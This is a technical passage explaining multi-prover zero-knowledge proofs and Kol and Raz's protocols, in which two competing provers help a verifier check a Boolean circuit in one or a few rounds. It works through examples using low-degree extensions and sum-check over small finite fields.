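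In their definition, the dishonest verifier also controls the cheating provers. An honest prover has to help the verifier reject false claims, and a curious verifier could exploit this. It could invent a contradictory message, attribute it to another prover or to noise on the line, and ask for evidence against it. The honest prover cannot tell an invented contradiction from a real one, so its replies must be safe even if the verifier wrote all the other messages.

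For this purpose the cheaters are limited to polynomial time, because a cheater with unlimited power could find the round trip and hand it to the verifier, and the honest prover could not prevent it. The guarantee of a correct answer must still hold against cheaters with unlimited power.

The simple protocol is known to pass this test only when no round trip exists, because the honest prover then sends nothing for the simulator to imitate. If there is a round trip, the simulator would have to produce it, and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time for every map.

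### Proving that a route exists without showing it

Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes a way for a single prover to show that it knows a round trip through every town, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. The prover uses lockable boxes to which only it has the keys. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover puts the name of each town into a numbered box, in random order. For every pair of these boxes it fills one more box, with a 1 if a road joins the two towns and a 0 if not. It locks everything and gives the boxes to the verifier.
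2. The verifier tosses a coin and either asks to see the whole map or asks to see a round trip.
3. If the verifier asked for the map, the prover opens every box, and the verifier checks that the contents match the original map. If it asked for a trip, the prover opens only the pair boxes along its route, and the verifier checks that they form a single loop through all the numbers and that each contains a 1.

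With five towns, there are five boxes for names and ten for pairs. If the verifier asks for a trip, the prover opens five of the pair boxes and leaves all the names locked. The verifier sees a loop through five numbered towns, but the prover numbered them at random, so every loop was equally likely and the verifier learns nothing about the real route.

If the map has no round trip, a cheating prover can prepare for only one of the two requests. It can lock up the true map and fail when asked for a round trip, or lock up a false map that contains a round trip and fail when asked for the map. It passes each round with probability at most 1/2, and all k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ.

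The simulator guesses the verifier's request in advance by tossing its own coin, then locks up either the true map or an arbitrary loop to match. Because the boxes are locked, the verifier's choice can't depend on what is inside, so the guess is right half the time. When the guess is wrong, the simulator returns the verifier's program to its state at the start of the round and tries again. Each round takes two tries on average.

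In practice the prover encrypts the contents instead of locking them in boxes. The encryption must hide them from a polynomial-time verifier, and each encrypted message must have only one possible decryption. A cheater with unlimited computing power can read anyone's encrypted messages, but it cannot reveal two different contents for one of its own.

### Ninety-nine chances to guess right

Feige and colleagues adapt this protocol to n provers, n − 1 of which may cheat. The verifier asks all of them for an encrypted map, makes a separate random request about each map it receives, and counts the round as passed if at least one prover answers correctly. If a round trip exists, the honest prover passes every round. If none exists, the honest prover sends no map, and only the cheaters can pass the round. The difficulty is in repeating the protocol, as a case with n = 100 provers, 99 of them cheaters,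 shows.

Running 100 rounds one after another works on an addressable network, because the verifier can require the same prover to pass them all, and each cheater does so with probability only 1/2¹⁰⁰. It doesn't work on a broadcast network, where a different cheater can pass each time. The chance that all 99 cheaters fail a given round is 1/2⁹⁹, so in every round at least one of them will almost certainly pass. If the replies are unsigned, the verifier cannot distinguish one prover that always answered correctly from 99 cheaters that each failed about half the time.

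Suppose instead that each prover sends 100 encrypted maps at once and must answer all 100 requests correctly. The cheaters have almost no chance, even on a broadcast network. However, the simulator would have to guess all 100 requests at once, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. Blum had already noted that he did not know how to prove a parallel version of his protocol zero-knowledge, because he saw no efficient way to simulate the prover.

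Goldreich (2003), summarising his work with Krawczyk, writes that protocols with a fixed number of rounds, public coins and a negligible chance of error cannot be proved zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator, which runs the verifier's program without examining its code. This does not prove that they leak information, since another kind of simulator might work. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, proved a stronger result about a close relative of Blum's protocol. In this relative, the prover shows that it can colour a network with three colours so that no neighbours match. Running many copies in parallel is not zero-knowledge, assuming that learning with errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Goldreich and Kahan, in *How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP*, use a different design to give zero-knowledge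 proofs with a fixed number of rounds for every problem in NP, for example on the assumption that factoring certain large numbers is hard.

Feige and colleagues combine the two methods. Each prover sends log₂ n encrypted maps at once, and the verifier repeats this n times. A cheater gets through one repetition with probability (1/2)^(log₂ n) = 1/n. The probability that at least one of n − 1 cheaters gets through is

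1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which stays below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, however large n is. The cheaters must succeed in all n repetitions, and the probability of that falls exponentially.

For n = 100, log₂ n is about 6.6, so each prover sends seven maps. A single cheater answers all seven requests correctly with probability 1/128. The chance that at least one of the 99 cheaters does so is 1 − (127/128)⁹⁹, or about 54%. The chance of this happening in all 100 repetitions is about 0.54¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷. The simulator has to guess only seven requests at a time, which takes 128 tries on average, and after a wrong guess it has to redo only the current repetition.

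| Method on a broadcast network, n = 100 | Chance that the cheaters succeed | Simulator's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds, one map each | almost 1 | 200 |
| 1 round, 100 maps each | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 rounds, 7 maps each | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 12,800 |

If some repetition brings no correct reply, no round trip exists, so the combined protocol covers co-NP too, as the simple one does.

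### Playing with encrypted positions

Theorem 3 extends zero knowledge to all of PSPACE by encrypting the hyper-game, in which provers move on a matrix of positions. The verifier's main job is to stack the rows it receives into a new matrix and send it back, which it can do without reading the entries. The provers can break the encryption, so they decrypt the matrix, choose their moves and encrypt the new rows.

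In the game with a pile of four counters, the verifier would receive an encrypted 3 as the honest prover's first row and an encrypted 2 as the cheater's. It would stack the two rows and return them without learning the size of either pile. It can't tell from the encrypted matrices who is winning.

After the game, the verifier holds an encrypted record of all the moves and must check that the record, if decrypted, would show a win for White. This question is in NP because the decryption is a witness that can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time procedure can therefore translate the question into a map that allows a round trip exactly when the answer is "yes". The verifier then runs the combined protocol on that map and learns who won without seeing any of the moves.

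Feige and colleagues outline this argument and leave the full proof to the reader. They say that it extends to any protocol in which the verifier only passes messages back and forth. It does not work when the verifier's next action depends on a message's content or on its own coin tosses, because the verifier would not know what to do when the messages are encrypted. The method therefore doesn't apply directly to the protocols with private questions that reach EXP.

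Theorem 3 also assumes that secure encryption functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would show that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. Only the secrecy of the moves depends on this assumption. If someone found a fast way to break the encryption, the verifier could read the whole game, but the cheaters could not mislead it any more easily, since they could already break the encryption.

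Feige and colleagues also suggest a way to do without encryption, but it requires trusting more provers. If at least two provers are honest, no prover can communicate with another, and the honest ones share a random string, then the methods of Ben-Or and colleagues give perfect zero-knowledge proofs for NP. Simulated conversations in these proofs have exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could learn nothing more from the real ones. The result also covers co-NP, because the verifier can swap its two outputs. Feige and colleagues left open how far beyond these classes it extends.

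## Checking a circuit in one round with two competing provers

In the earlier protocols, the honest prover can need exponential time to find a winning move in a PSPACE game. Kol and Raz apply the one-honest-prover assumption to computations that an ordinary computer can finish. The provers run the whole computation so that the verifier can get the result without following every step. The verifier sends each prover one message, receives one reply from each, and decides. Their protocol builds on Feige and Kilian's one-round method for PSPACE.

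### A known circuit and an unseen input

The computation is a Boolean circuit C, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by an operation such as AND or OR. The circuit's size s is its number of wires, and its depth d is its number of layers of gates. Kol and Raz number the layers from the output, so layer 0 holds the output gate and layer d holds the input bits. Each gate in layer i takes its two values from layer i + 1.

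The verifier knows the circuit C but not the input x. Both provers know x, and at least one of them is honest. Each has a private line to the verifier, and they can't communicate with each other. Suppose prover 1 claims that C(x) = 1 and prover 0 claims that C(x) = 0. The verifier may err with probability at most ε = 1/log₂ s, where s is the number of wires in the circuit. For a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) wires, ε is 5%.

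The verifier may also read one trusted value, the low-degree extension of x (an encoding of x) at a single random point.

No protocol could work without this reading. Suppose that C(x) = 1 and C(y) = 0 for two inputs x and y. In the first case, the true input is x, prover 1 is honest, and prover 0 behaves as an honest prover would if the input were y. In the second case, the true input is y, prover 0 is honest, and prover 1 behaves as an honest prover would if the input were x. The verifier receives the same messages in both cases, but the correct outputs differ, so without the reading it would be wrong at least half the time in at least one case. The reading lets the verifier tell the cases apart because the encodings of x and y differ at almost every point.

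A verifier that has x can calculate the reading itself, in time almost linear in the length of x. Kol and Raz, crediting Aaronson and Wigderson, note that two parties who each hold half of x can also obtain it. The encoding is a weighted sum of the bits, so each party adds up its own half and one sends its total to the other.

### How the encoding works

The encoding uses arithmetic in a finite field F, which is a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If F has 17 elements, they are 0 to 16, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. For example, 5 × 7 = 35 becomes 1, and −4 becomes 13.

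Suppose the bits 1, 0, 1 are at positions 0, 1 and 2. The only polynomial of degree at most 2 with these values is (t − 1)². The low-degree extension of the bits is this polynomial evaluated at all 17 positions. For example, it equals 16 at t = 5.

If the last bit changes, the data become 1, 0, 0 and the polynomial becomes 9(t − 1)(t − 2), which equals 6 at t = 5. The two polynomials agree only at positions 0 and 1, so changing one bit of the data changes 15 of the 17 values. A verifier that reads one random position will probably notice the change.

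For longer data, Kol and Raz use a grid whose points have m coordinates, each from a small set H = {0, …, h − 1}, so the grid holds hᵐ values. The low-degree extension is the only polynomial in m variables that matches the data on the grid and has degree at most h − 1 in each variable. It is defined at every point with coordinates in F, not only on the grid.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance that a random test misses a difference between two polynomials. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. If two different polynomials have total degree at most D, they agree at a random point with probability at most D/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For the two polynomials above, the bound is 2/17, which is their exact probability of agreeing. In a field much larger than D, two polynomials that agree at a random point are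 almost certainly the same.

### Writing each layer as a sum over the next

Kol and Raz place the gate values of each layer on such a grid. Let Vᵢ be the values in layer i and Ṽᵢ their low-degree extension. The output C(x) is then Ṽ₀(0, …, 0), and the trusted reading of x is a value of Ṽ_d.

The value of a gate is a quadratic expression in the values of the layer below. On input bits a and b, an AND gate outputs a · b and an OR gate outputs a + b − a · b. Kol and Raz give every layer an extra gate whose value is always 1, so that they can write a as a · 1 and b as b · 1, and every term becomes a product of exactly two gate values.

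The value of Ṽᵢ at any point z is a weighted sum of the gate values in layer i. Replacing each gate value by its quadratic expression gives

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ Bᵢ(z, u, v) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(u) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(v),

where the sum runs over all pairs of grid points u and v. The weight Bᵢ is a polynomial of low degree that records which gates are connected and how. It depends on the circuit but not on x, so the verifier can calculate it.

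One example is a circuit with a single AND gate and the input bits 1 and 0. The grid has one coordinate and H = {0, 1}, so the first bit is at position 0 and the second at position 1. The extension of the input is Ṽ₁(t) = 1 − t. The weight is B(u, v) = (1 − u) · v, which equals 1 for the pair (0, 1) and 0 for the other three pairs. The sum therefore reduces to the term for (0, 1), which is 1 × 0 = 0, the correct output.

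For a circuit with a million wires, the sum has about 10¹³ terms, so the verifier needs a way to check it without adding up every term.

### The baseline: one prover and many rounds

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solve this problem with a single untrusted prover in *Delegating Computation* (2017, first presented in 2008). MIT's course notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) start with a simpler idea that fails. The verifier asks for the two values that enter the output gate, picks one at random, asks for the two values that enter the gate that produced it, and continues down to the input. A prover that lies about a gate's output must also lie about at least one of the gate's two inputs. But it may lie about only one, so the verifier may have to pick the false value at every layer to catch the lie. For a circuit with d layers, the chance of this can be as low as 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in a million for 20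 layers.

Low-degree extensions improve these odds, because a single false gate value changes the extension of its layer almost everywhere. The verifier moves from one layer to the next with sum-check, a procedure that fixes one variable of a sum at a time. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) gives the full procedure.

Suppose an AND gate has inputs 1 and 0, and a prover falsely claims that it outputs 1. To support this, the prover also claims that both inputs are 1.

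1. The prover sends a polynomial in u, supposedly the sum over both values of v. It sends 1 − u. The verifier checks that the values at u = 0 and u = 1 add up to the claimed output: 1 + 0 = 1. It then picks a random value, u = 5, where the polynomial equals −4, which is 13.
2. The prover sends a polynomial in v, supposedly the terms of the sum with u = 5. It sends 13v. The verifier checks that the values at v = 0 and v = 1 add up to 13, and picks a random value, v = 3, where the polynomial equals 39, which is 5.
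3. The verifier now has to check a single product, B(5, 3) · Ṽ₁(5) · Ṽ₁(3) = 5. It calculates B(5, 3) = (1 − 5) × 3, which is also 5. So Ṽ₁(5) · Ṽ₁(3) must equal 1.

The true values are Ṽ₁(5) = 13 and Ṽ₁(3) = 15, and their product is 8. The prover must therefore lie about at least one of them, so its false claim about the output becomes a false claim about two points of the layer below.

If the verifier followed up on both points separately, the number of claims would double at every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the two claims to one by drawing a line through the two points. In the example, the line is 5 − 2t, which equals 5 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1. The prover sends the values of Ṽ₁ along this line as a polynomial in t. The true polynomial is 2t − 4, but a prover that has claimed the value 1 at both points has to send the constant 1.

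The verifier picks t = 4, which gives the point 14. This layer is the input, so the verifier uses its trusted reading and finds Ṽ₁(14) = 4. The prover's polynomial gives 1, so the verifier rejects. The prover would have passed this last check only if the verifier had picked t = 11, where 2t − 4 equals 1.

In a deeper circuit, the verifier repeats this for every layer and reads x only at the end. The number of rounds and the number of bits exchanged are both d · polylog(s), where polylog(s) is a fixed power of log s. An honest prover runs in time polynomial in s. As in other single-prover proofs, a dishonest prover can leave the verifier without an answer.

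The chance of error also grows with the depth. At each layer, a false claim may turn into a true one by luck, and the prover can then answer everything truthfully from there on. Jin adds up these chances and gets a bound of 5mdδ/|F|, where δ is the highest degree in any one variable. With m = 5, δ = 19 and a field of 480,000 elements, the bound is about 2% for 20 layers but 99% for 1,000 layers, so a deeper circuit needs a larger field.

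The rounds are necessary because the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random value. If the prover in the example had known that the verifier would pick u = 5, it could have sent 15(u − 5). This polynomial equals 10 at u = 0 and 8 at u = 1, which add up to 18, or 1 modulo 17, as required. At u = 5 it equals 0, the true value of the sum. The prover could then have told the truth for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would have accepted the wrong output.

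### Asking every question at once

Kol and Raz have the verifier send all its questions at once, which seems to give the provers this advantage. They avoid the problem by dividing the questions between the two provers. Each prover learns a curve or line that contains the test point, but not where the point lies on it.

Here, a curve assigns a point to every t in F, and each coordinate of the point is a polynomial in t. A line is a curve of degree 1. The provers report partial sums, which are the values of the large sum when its first few variables are fixed and the rest run over H. Sum-check relies on the fact that a partial sum with some variables fixed at a point a equals the total of the h partial sums in which the next variable is also fixed, at 0, 1, …, h − 1.

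The verifier prepares its questions for one variable as follows:

1. It draws a random curve that passes through those h points at positions 0 to h − 1, and sends the curve to prover 1. An honest prover 1 replies with a polynomial T, which gives the partial sums along the curve.
2. It picks a secret position γ on the curve, outside H. It draws a random line that starts at this point, and sends the line to prover 0. An honest prover 0 replies with a polynomial Q, which gives the partial sums along the line.
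3. It picks a secret position δ on the line, other than the start. This point has one more fixed variable than a, and it takes the place of a when the verifier moves on to the next variable.

The sum has 2m variables. Once the verifier has fixed them all, it has two points in layer i + 1, u and v, with m coordinates each. It draws a random curve of degree 2 that passes through u at position 0 and v at position 1, and sends the curve to prover 1. An honest prover 1 replies with a polynomial U that gives the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ along the curve. The verifier then picks a secret position ζ on the curve and sends the point z at ζ to prover 0. The questions about the next layer start from z.

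Prover 0 therefore knows each point z, while prover 1 knows only the curve that contains it. So prover 1 has to report its partial sums for every possible z on that curve, which gives T a second variable.

The verifier's choices don't depend on the provers' answers, so it can draw the curves, lines and points for all the layers before it contacts the provers. Kol and Raz show (Theorem 3.4) that the resulting protocol takes one round, exchanges d · polylog(s) bits, and reads the encoding of x once.

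The verifier tests each polynomial at a secret position and then uses it at positions the sender knows:

| Polynomial | Sender | Secret test position | Where the verifier then uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | prover 1 | ζ | 0 and 1, for the values at u and v |
| T | prover 1 | γ, together with the ζ of the current layer | 0 to h − 1, for the h partial sums it adds up |
| Q | prover 0 | δ | 0, the start of the line |

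For example, prover 1 may want to lie about T at positions 0 to h − 1, because those values enter the sum. But a low-degree polynomial that differs from the true one at any of these positions differs from it almost everywhere, so very likely at γ too.

The curves have a higher degree than they need to pass through the required points, to hide the secret position δ from prover 0. A line would be enough to join u and v, but prover 0 also holds a line of candidates for the pair (u, v), with the true pair at position δ. If z were on the line through u and v, prover 0 could find δ by looking for the candidate pair whose line contains z. A random curve of degree 2 prevents this because z is equally likely to be any point, whatever u and v are. The curves for T have one extra degree for the same reason.

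The verifier must also send each prover its message privately. Prover 0's line starts at the point in position γ on prover 1's curve, so anyone who saw both messages could work out γ. The protocol would therefore fail on a broadcast network.

### From the input back to the output

The verifier drew its questions from the output down to the input. It checks the replies in the opposite order, because the only value it can trust at the start is its reading of x. It begins with this reading as the value of Ṽ_d at the last point z. For each layer i, from d − 1 up to 0, it then does the following:

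1. It checks that U at position ζ equals the value it already has for Ṽᵢ₊₁(z). If so, it takes U(0) and U(1) as the values at u and v.
2. It multiplies these two values by the weight Bᵢ, and checks that the Q for all 2m variables equals this product at position δ.
3. It checks that the T for the same variables agrees with Q at the point where the line leaves the curve. If so, it adds up the values of T at positions 0 to h − 1.
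4. It checks that the Q with one fewer variable equals this total at its own secret position δ.

The verifier repeats steps 3 and 4 until no fixed variables remain. The last Q then gives the value of Ṽᵢ at its point z, which the verifier uses in step 1 for the next layer up.

If a polynomial from prover 1 fails its check, the verifier stops and outputs 0, prover 0's answer. If a polynomial from prover 0 fails, it outputs 1. If every polynomial passes, the verifier outputs the value it has reached for Ṽ₀(0, …, 0), which is C(x).

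The AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 shows what a cheater can try. Prover 0 is honest, and prover 1 wants the verifier to output 1. If prover 1 pretends that both input bits are 1, its U is false and will probably disagree with the reading of x. Suppose instead that it sends a true U and lies about the first variable. The true T is 0 everywhere, and its values at positions 0 and 1 should add up to the output, 0. Prover 1 wants them to add up to 1. It may use a polynomial of degree at most 4, so it sends

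T(t) = 15(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)(t − 5).

The values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, and the polynomial has the true value 0 at positions 2, 3, 4 and 5. Prover 1 passes the test if γ is one of these four positions. The verifier picks γ from the 15 positions outside H, so this happens with probability 4/15, or about 27%. If prover 1 passes, prover 0's true polynomial disagrees with the false total in the next step, so the verifier blames prover 0 and outputs 1. With the other 11 values of γ, the verifier catches prover 1 and outputs 0. A field of 17 elements is far too small for the real protocol, which uses a much larger one to make this error unlikely.

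### Why the first false polynomial exposes its sender

Every polynomial checked before the first false one is true, so the verifier compares the first false polynomial with a true value. If the polynomial fails this check, the prover that sent it has departed from the protocol. At least one prover is honest, so the other prover must be, and its claim about C(x) is correct. The verifier doesn't need to know the correct polynomial or check anything further.

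A true polynomial always passes if everything before it was true, so the verifier can blame an honest prover only after missing a lie. The remaining risk is that, as in the example, the first false polynomial happens to have the correct value at the test position. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of this, but only if the test position is random from the sender's point of view.

Kol and Raz show in Propositions 1 and 2 that prover 1's message contains no information about γ or ζ, and in Propositions 3 and 4 that prover 0's message contains no information about δ. In Proposition 5, they show that the values of a true T at positions 0 to h − 1 add up to the value of a true Q at δ, which is why the sum in step 4 is correct.

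However, the analysis covers only the cases in which a given polynomial is the first false one, so the test position has to remain random within those cases, which is the subject of Proposition 6. Suppose that prover 1 sends the false polynomial. If prover 0 could also lie, it might lie earlier only for some starting points of its line. Knowing that prover 1's polynomial was the first false one would then give information about where the line starts, and so about γ. The positions that remain likely might be exactly those where the false polynomial has the correct value.

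This can't happen if prover 0 is honest, because all its polynomials are true. Whether prover 1's polynomial is the first false one then depends only on the message prover 1 received and its own random choices. Both are independent of γ and ζ, so the test position stays random. The proof uses the honest prover for this as well as for identifying the liar.

This argument also explains why the error doesn't grow with the number of layers. In any run, at most one polynomial is the first false one. Let p(F) be the probability that this is the polynomial F. If a false polynomial passes its test with probability at most ε, the total probability of an error is at most

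Σ p(F) · ε ≤ ε,

because the probabilities p(F) add up to at most 1. In the single-prover protocol, a false claim goes down through the layers and may turn into a true one at each of them. With two provers, the verifier works upwards from a true value and stops at the first failure, so a cheater has to get its first lie past a single test.

### The numbers for a million wires

Kol and Raz choose their parameters from the size of the circuit alone. For s = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 wires, they are as follows:

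- **Grid side:** h = log₂ s = 20.
- **Number of coordinates:** m = 5, the smallest number for which 20ᵐ is at least s. Four coordinates would give only 160,000 grid points, while five give 3,200,000.
- **Field size:** at least 12mh³ = 12 × 5 × 8,000 = 480,000 elements.
- **Total degree of any polynomial the provers send:** below 6mh² = 6 × 5 × 400 = 12,000.

A false polynomial therefore passes its test with probability about 12,000/480,000, or 2.5%. The exact bound is slightly higher because the verifier excludes a few positions, such as the 20 elements of H when it picks γ, but the bound is still well below the 5% the theorem allows.

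Each layer involves one U, eleven Qs and ten Ts, so the verifier makes 22 checks per layer, or 440 for a circuit with 20 layers. The error stays at about 2.5% whether the circuit has 20 layers or 1,000, because only the first false polynomial matters. Adding up 2.5% for each of the 440 checks would give 1,100%, which is too large to be a useful bound.

Kol and Raz note that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who independently obtained a similar one-round result, can reduce the error further by running copies of such a protocol in parallel.

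The amount of communication is less impressive at this size. Kol and Raz count at most 6mh² coefficients for each polynomial, which is right for U and Q but not for T. T has two variables, so it can have many more coefficients than its degree. The largest T has degree up to 190 in one variable and 7,600 in the other, so it can have 191 × 7,601 coefficients, or about 1.45 million. All the polynomials for one layer come to about 8 million coefficients, several times the number of wires in the whole circuit.

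This doesn't affect the theorem, because the count is still a fixed power of log s, but it means the protocol is worthwhile only for much larger circuits. For s = 2⁴⁰, the same calculation gives about 265 million coefficients per layer, compared with a trillion wires. With h = 20 and m = 5, the single-prover protocol sends only about 500 field elements per layer, or 10,000 for 20 layers, but it takes 11 rounds per layer, or 220 in total. If one of the two provers is honest, a single round is enough, and the field does not have to grow with the depth.

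### If both provers lie

The verifier in this protocol always outputs 0 or 1. It never needs the "reject" symbol, because a failed check counts in favour of the other prover.

If neither prover is honest, the output can be wrong even when one of them gives the right answer. Suppose that C(x) = 1 and prover 1 says so, but makes an arithmetic mistake in one coefficient of its first polynomial. The verifier compares the polynomial with its reading of x, almost certainly finds a difference, and accepts prover 0's answer of 0. The verifier read x correctly and was right that prover 1's polynomial was false, but prover 0's answer was false too.

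The assumption therefore requires an honest prover to do more than give the right answer. In a circuit with 20 layers, an honest prover 1 must send 220 correct polynomials.

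## Using more rounds to exchange fewer bits

In the one-round protocol, the provers send polynomials for every layer of the circuit, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the depth d. For a circuit with a trillion (2⁴⁰) wires and a million layers, they would send about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ coefficients, over 200 times the number of wires. Kol and Raz avoid most of this by letting the verifier question the provers several times. Their main result, Theorem 3.3, gives a protocol with r rounds that exchanges

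d^(1/r) · polylog(s)

bits, for any whole number r from 1 to log₂ d. The verifier still errs with probability at most 1/log₂ s, and it still reads the encoding of the input at no more than one point.

### Searching for the place where the provers part

If two provers agree on the input but disagree on the output, they must start to disagree somewhere in between. The verifier uses r − 1 rounds to narrow the location down to a slice of the circuit. In the last round, it runs the one-round protocol only on that slice.

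Each search round goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks k layers, spread evenly over the part of the circuit still in question. Here k = 2⌈d^(1/r)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. For each of these layers, it sends prover 1 a curve and prover 0 one point z on it, as in the one-round protocol. Prover 1 replies with the polynomial U for that curve, and prover 0 with the single value at z.
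3. The verifier evaluates U at the secret position of z and compares the result with prover 0's value.
4. It finds two neighbouring layers among those it picked, such that the provers agree at the one nearer the input and disagree at the one nearer the output. The next round searches between these two.

The verifier includes the input and output layers in the first search round. If the provers agree on the output, it reports their answer and stops. If they disagree about the encoding of the input, it reads the true value at the point where they disagree and accepts the answer of the prover that gave that value. It needs the trusted reading only in this case. Otherwise, the provers agree on the input but disagree on the output, so step 4 always finds a suitable pair.

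For example, if the circuit has d = 9 and the protocol has r = 2, then k = 6. Suppose the verifier picks layers 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0, where 9 is the input and 0 the output. The provers agree at 9 and 7, disagree at 5, agree at 4, and disagree at 2 and 0. Although the cheater told the truth about layer 4, the verifier can still use either the slice from 7 to 5 or the one from 4 to 2, since each starts with agreement and ends with disagreement.

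Any value the provers agree on is correct, so the verifier can use the agreed value at the start of the slice in place of a trusted reading of the input. The one-round protocol then gives the verifier the value at the disputed point. If that value matches prover 0's claim, the verifier outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1.

Each search round shrinks the range by a factor of at least k/2, which is at least d^(1/r). With a million layers and r = 3, the factor is 100. The first search round reduces the range to about 10,000 layers and the second to about 100, within the limit of k = 200 that Kol and Raz set for the final slice.

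The table shows how the amount of communication falls for a circuit with a million layers and 2⁴⁰ wires. The last column multiplies the largest possible slice by 265 million, the number of coefficients per layer for a circuit of this size.

| Rounds r | Search rounds | k | Most coefficients in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no search | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 2 | 200 | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ |
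| 6 | 5 | 20 | 5.3 × 10⁹ |

The search itself requires little communication. For each layer the verifier asks about, prover 1 sends at most 625 coefficients and prover 0 sends one value. The provers send about one coefficient for every two wires in the circuit with two rounds, and about one for every 200 wires with six rounds.

Setting r = 1 gives a single round and d · polylog(s) bits. At the other extreme, Theorem 3.5 sets r to about log d / log log s, which reduces d^(1/r) to about log s and the total to polylog(s) bits, however deep the circuit is. In the example, log₂ d is about 20 and log₂ log₂ s is about 5.3, so four rounds are enough to bring d^(1/r) down to 32, below log₂ s = 40. Further rounds save fewer and fewer bits because the polylog(s) factor remains. With a grid of the same size, the single-prover protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues would take 17 rounds for each layer,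 or 17 million in total.

### A verifier that is faster than the circuit

A verifier can exchange few bits and still be slow. Its checks take polylog(s) time and do not depend on the circuit, except for the one that uses the wiring weight Bᵢ(z, u, v). For an arbitrary circuit, computing one weight can take time polynomial in s, and a verifier with that much time could evaluate the circuit without the provers.

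Theorem 3.6 removes this obstacle for log-space uniform circuits, whose descriptions a program can generate using memory proportional to log s. The restriction is mild, since log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size can decide every problem in P. The verifier runs in time d^(1/r) · polylog(s) and an honest prover in time polynomial in s. The error bound doubles to 2/log₂ s.

The verifier gets the weights from the provers, which is possible because a question about a weight is short. With 2⁴⁰ wires, each of the points z, u and v has eight coordinates of 23 bits, so the question is 552 bits long. A program can answer it using memory proportional to log s, which is polynomial in the question's length. Answering such questions is therefore in PSPACE, and Feige and Kilian's one-round refereed game can settle each one with polylog(s) bits.

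In the simplest version, this takes two more rounds:

- **Round r + 1:** The verifier sends both provers the points z, u and v for each layer of the final slice and asks for the weights. If the provers agree on all of them, the weights are correct and the verifier can finish its checks.
- **Round r + 2:** If the provers disagree, the verifier picks one disputed weight and has them play Feige and Kilian's game over it. The loser gave a false weight, so the other prover is honest and its answer about the circuit is correct.

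One disputed weight is enough, because the verifier only needs to find out which prover lied.

The honest prover must also be able to play this game in reasonable time. Kol and Raz note that in Feige and Kilian's original game, the honest prover might need more than polynomial time in s. They replace that game with their own one-round protocol, applied to a circuit that computes the weight. This circuit has size polynomial in s and depth polylog(s). Its weights are simple enough for the verifier to compute in polylog(s) time, so the verifier doesn't need a third protocol to check the second.

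The verifier must also avoid preparing questions for all d layers, which would take time proportional to d. It can draw the curves and lines for each layer separately, so it draws them only for the layers it asks about. It asks about at most rk layers, or 120 out of a million when r = 6.

### Folding the extra rounds into the last one

Kol and Raz then remove the two extra rounds. The verifier can't just ask for the weights in round r, because the points would reveal where it will test the polynomials.

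However, each prover already knows part of the question. Prover 1 knows u and v, which lie at fixed positions on one of its curves, and it knows a curve that contains z. Prover 0 knows z, and it knows a line that contains the pair (u, v). The verifier therefore asks each prover for the weights at every point that is possible from that prover's point of view:

- Prover 1 sends a polynomial W₁, which gives the weights for its fixed u and v as z moves along the curve.
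- Prover 0 sends a polynomial W₀, which gives the weights for its fixed z as the pair (u, v) moves along the line.

The verifier evaluates each polynomial at the position that only it knows. Both results should equal the weight Bᵢ(z, u, v). If the two results match, the weight is correct, and neither prover has learned anything new.

Folding in round r + 2 is harder because the verifier doesn't know until the replies arrive which weight the provers will dispute or what values they will claim. So it prepares a separate game for every possible dispute, and sends each prover its questions for all the disputes that fit what that prover knows. A prover could have made up these questions itself, so they don't help it find the test positions. Once the verifier knows the actual dispute, it reads only the replies for that game.

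The number of games per layer is a fixed power of log s, so the total still fits the theorem, but in practice it is enormous. To either prover, the unknown point and the two claimed values could each be any element of the field. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ wires, the field has at least 6.1 million elements, so each prover has to answer about 2 × 10²⁰ questions for every layer in the slice. This is far more than the number of wires, and it stays higher until circuits reach about 2⁸⁰ wires. For any circuit that someone could build, the two extra rounds take much less work.

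### Two players who each hold half the input

Kol and Raz suggest using their protocols to study how hard it is to compute a function, as well as to delegate computation. The idea comes from communication complexity. In its standard setting, Alice holds an n-bit string x, Bob holds an n-bit string y, and both know a function f. They want to find f(x, y) while exchanging as few bits as possible, and their computing time doesn't count. They never need more than n + 1 bits, since Bob can send Alice all of y and she can send back the answer.

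Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), proposed adding two competing provers that know both x and y. One argues that f(x, y) = 1 and the other that f(x, y) = 0. Alice and Bob together act as the verifier, and every bit anyone sends counts towards the total communication. Kol and Raz's formal version uses the same conditions on the provers and the error as the circuit protocol, and Alice gives the output.

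The circuit protocol also works in this setting because Alice and Bob can together compute the one trusted reading it needs, the value of the input's encoding at a point z. This value is a weighted sum of the input bits, with weights that depend only on z, so each player can sum the terms for their own half of the input.

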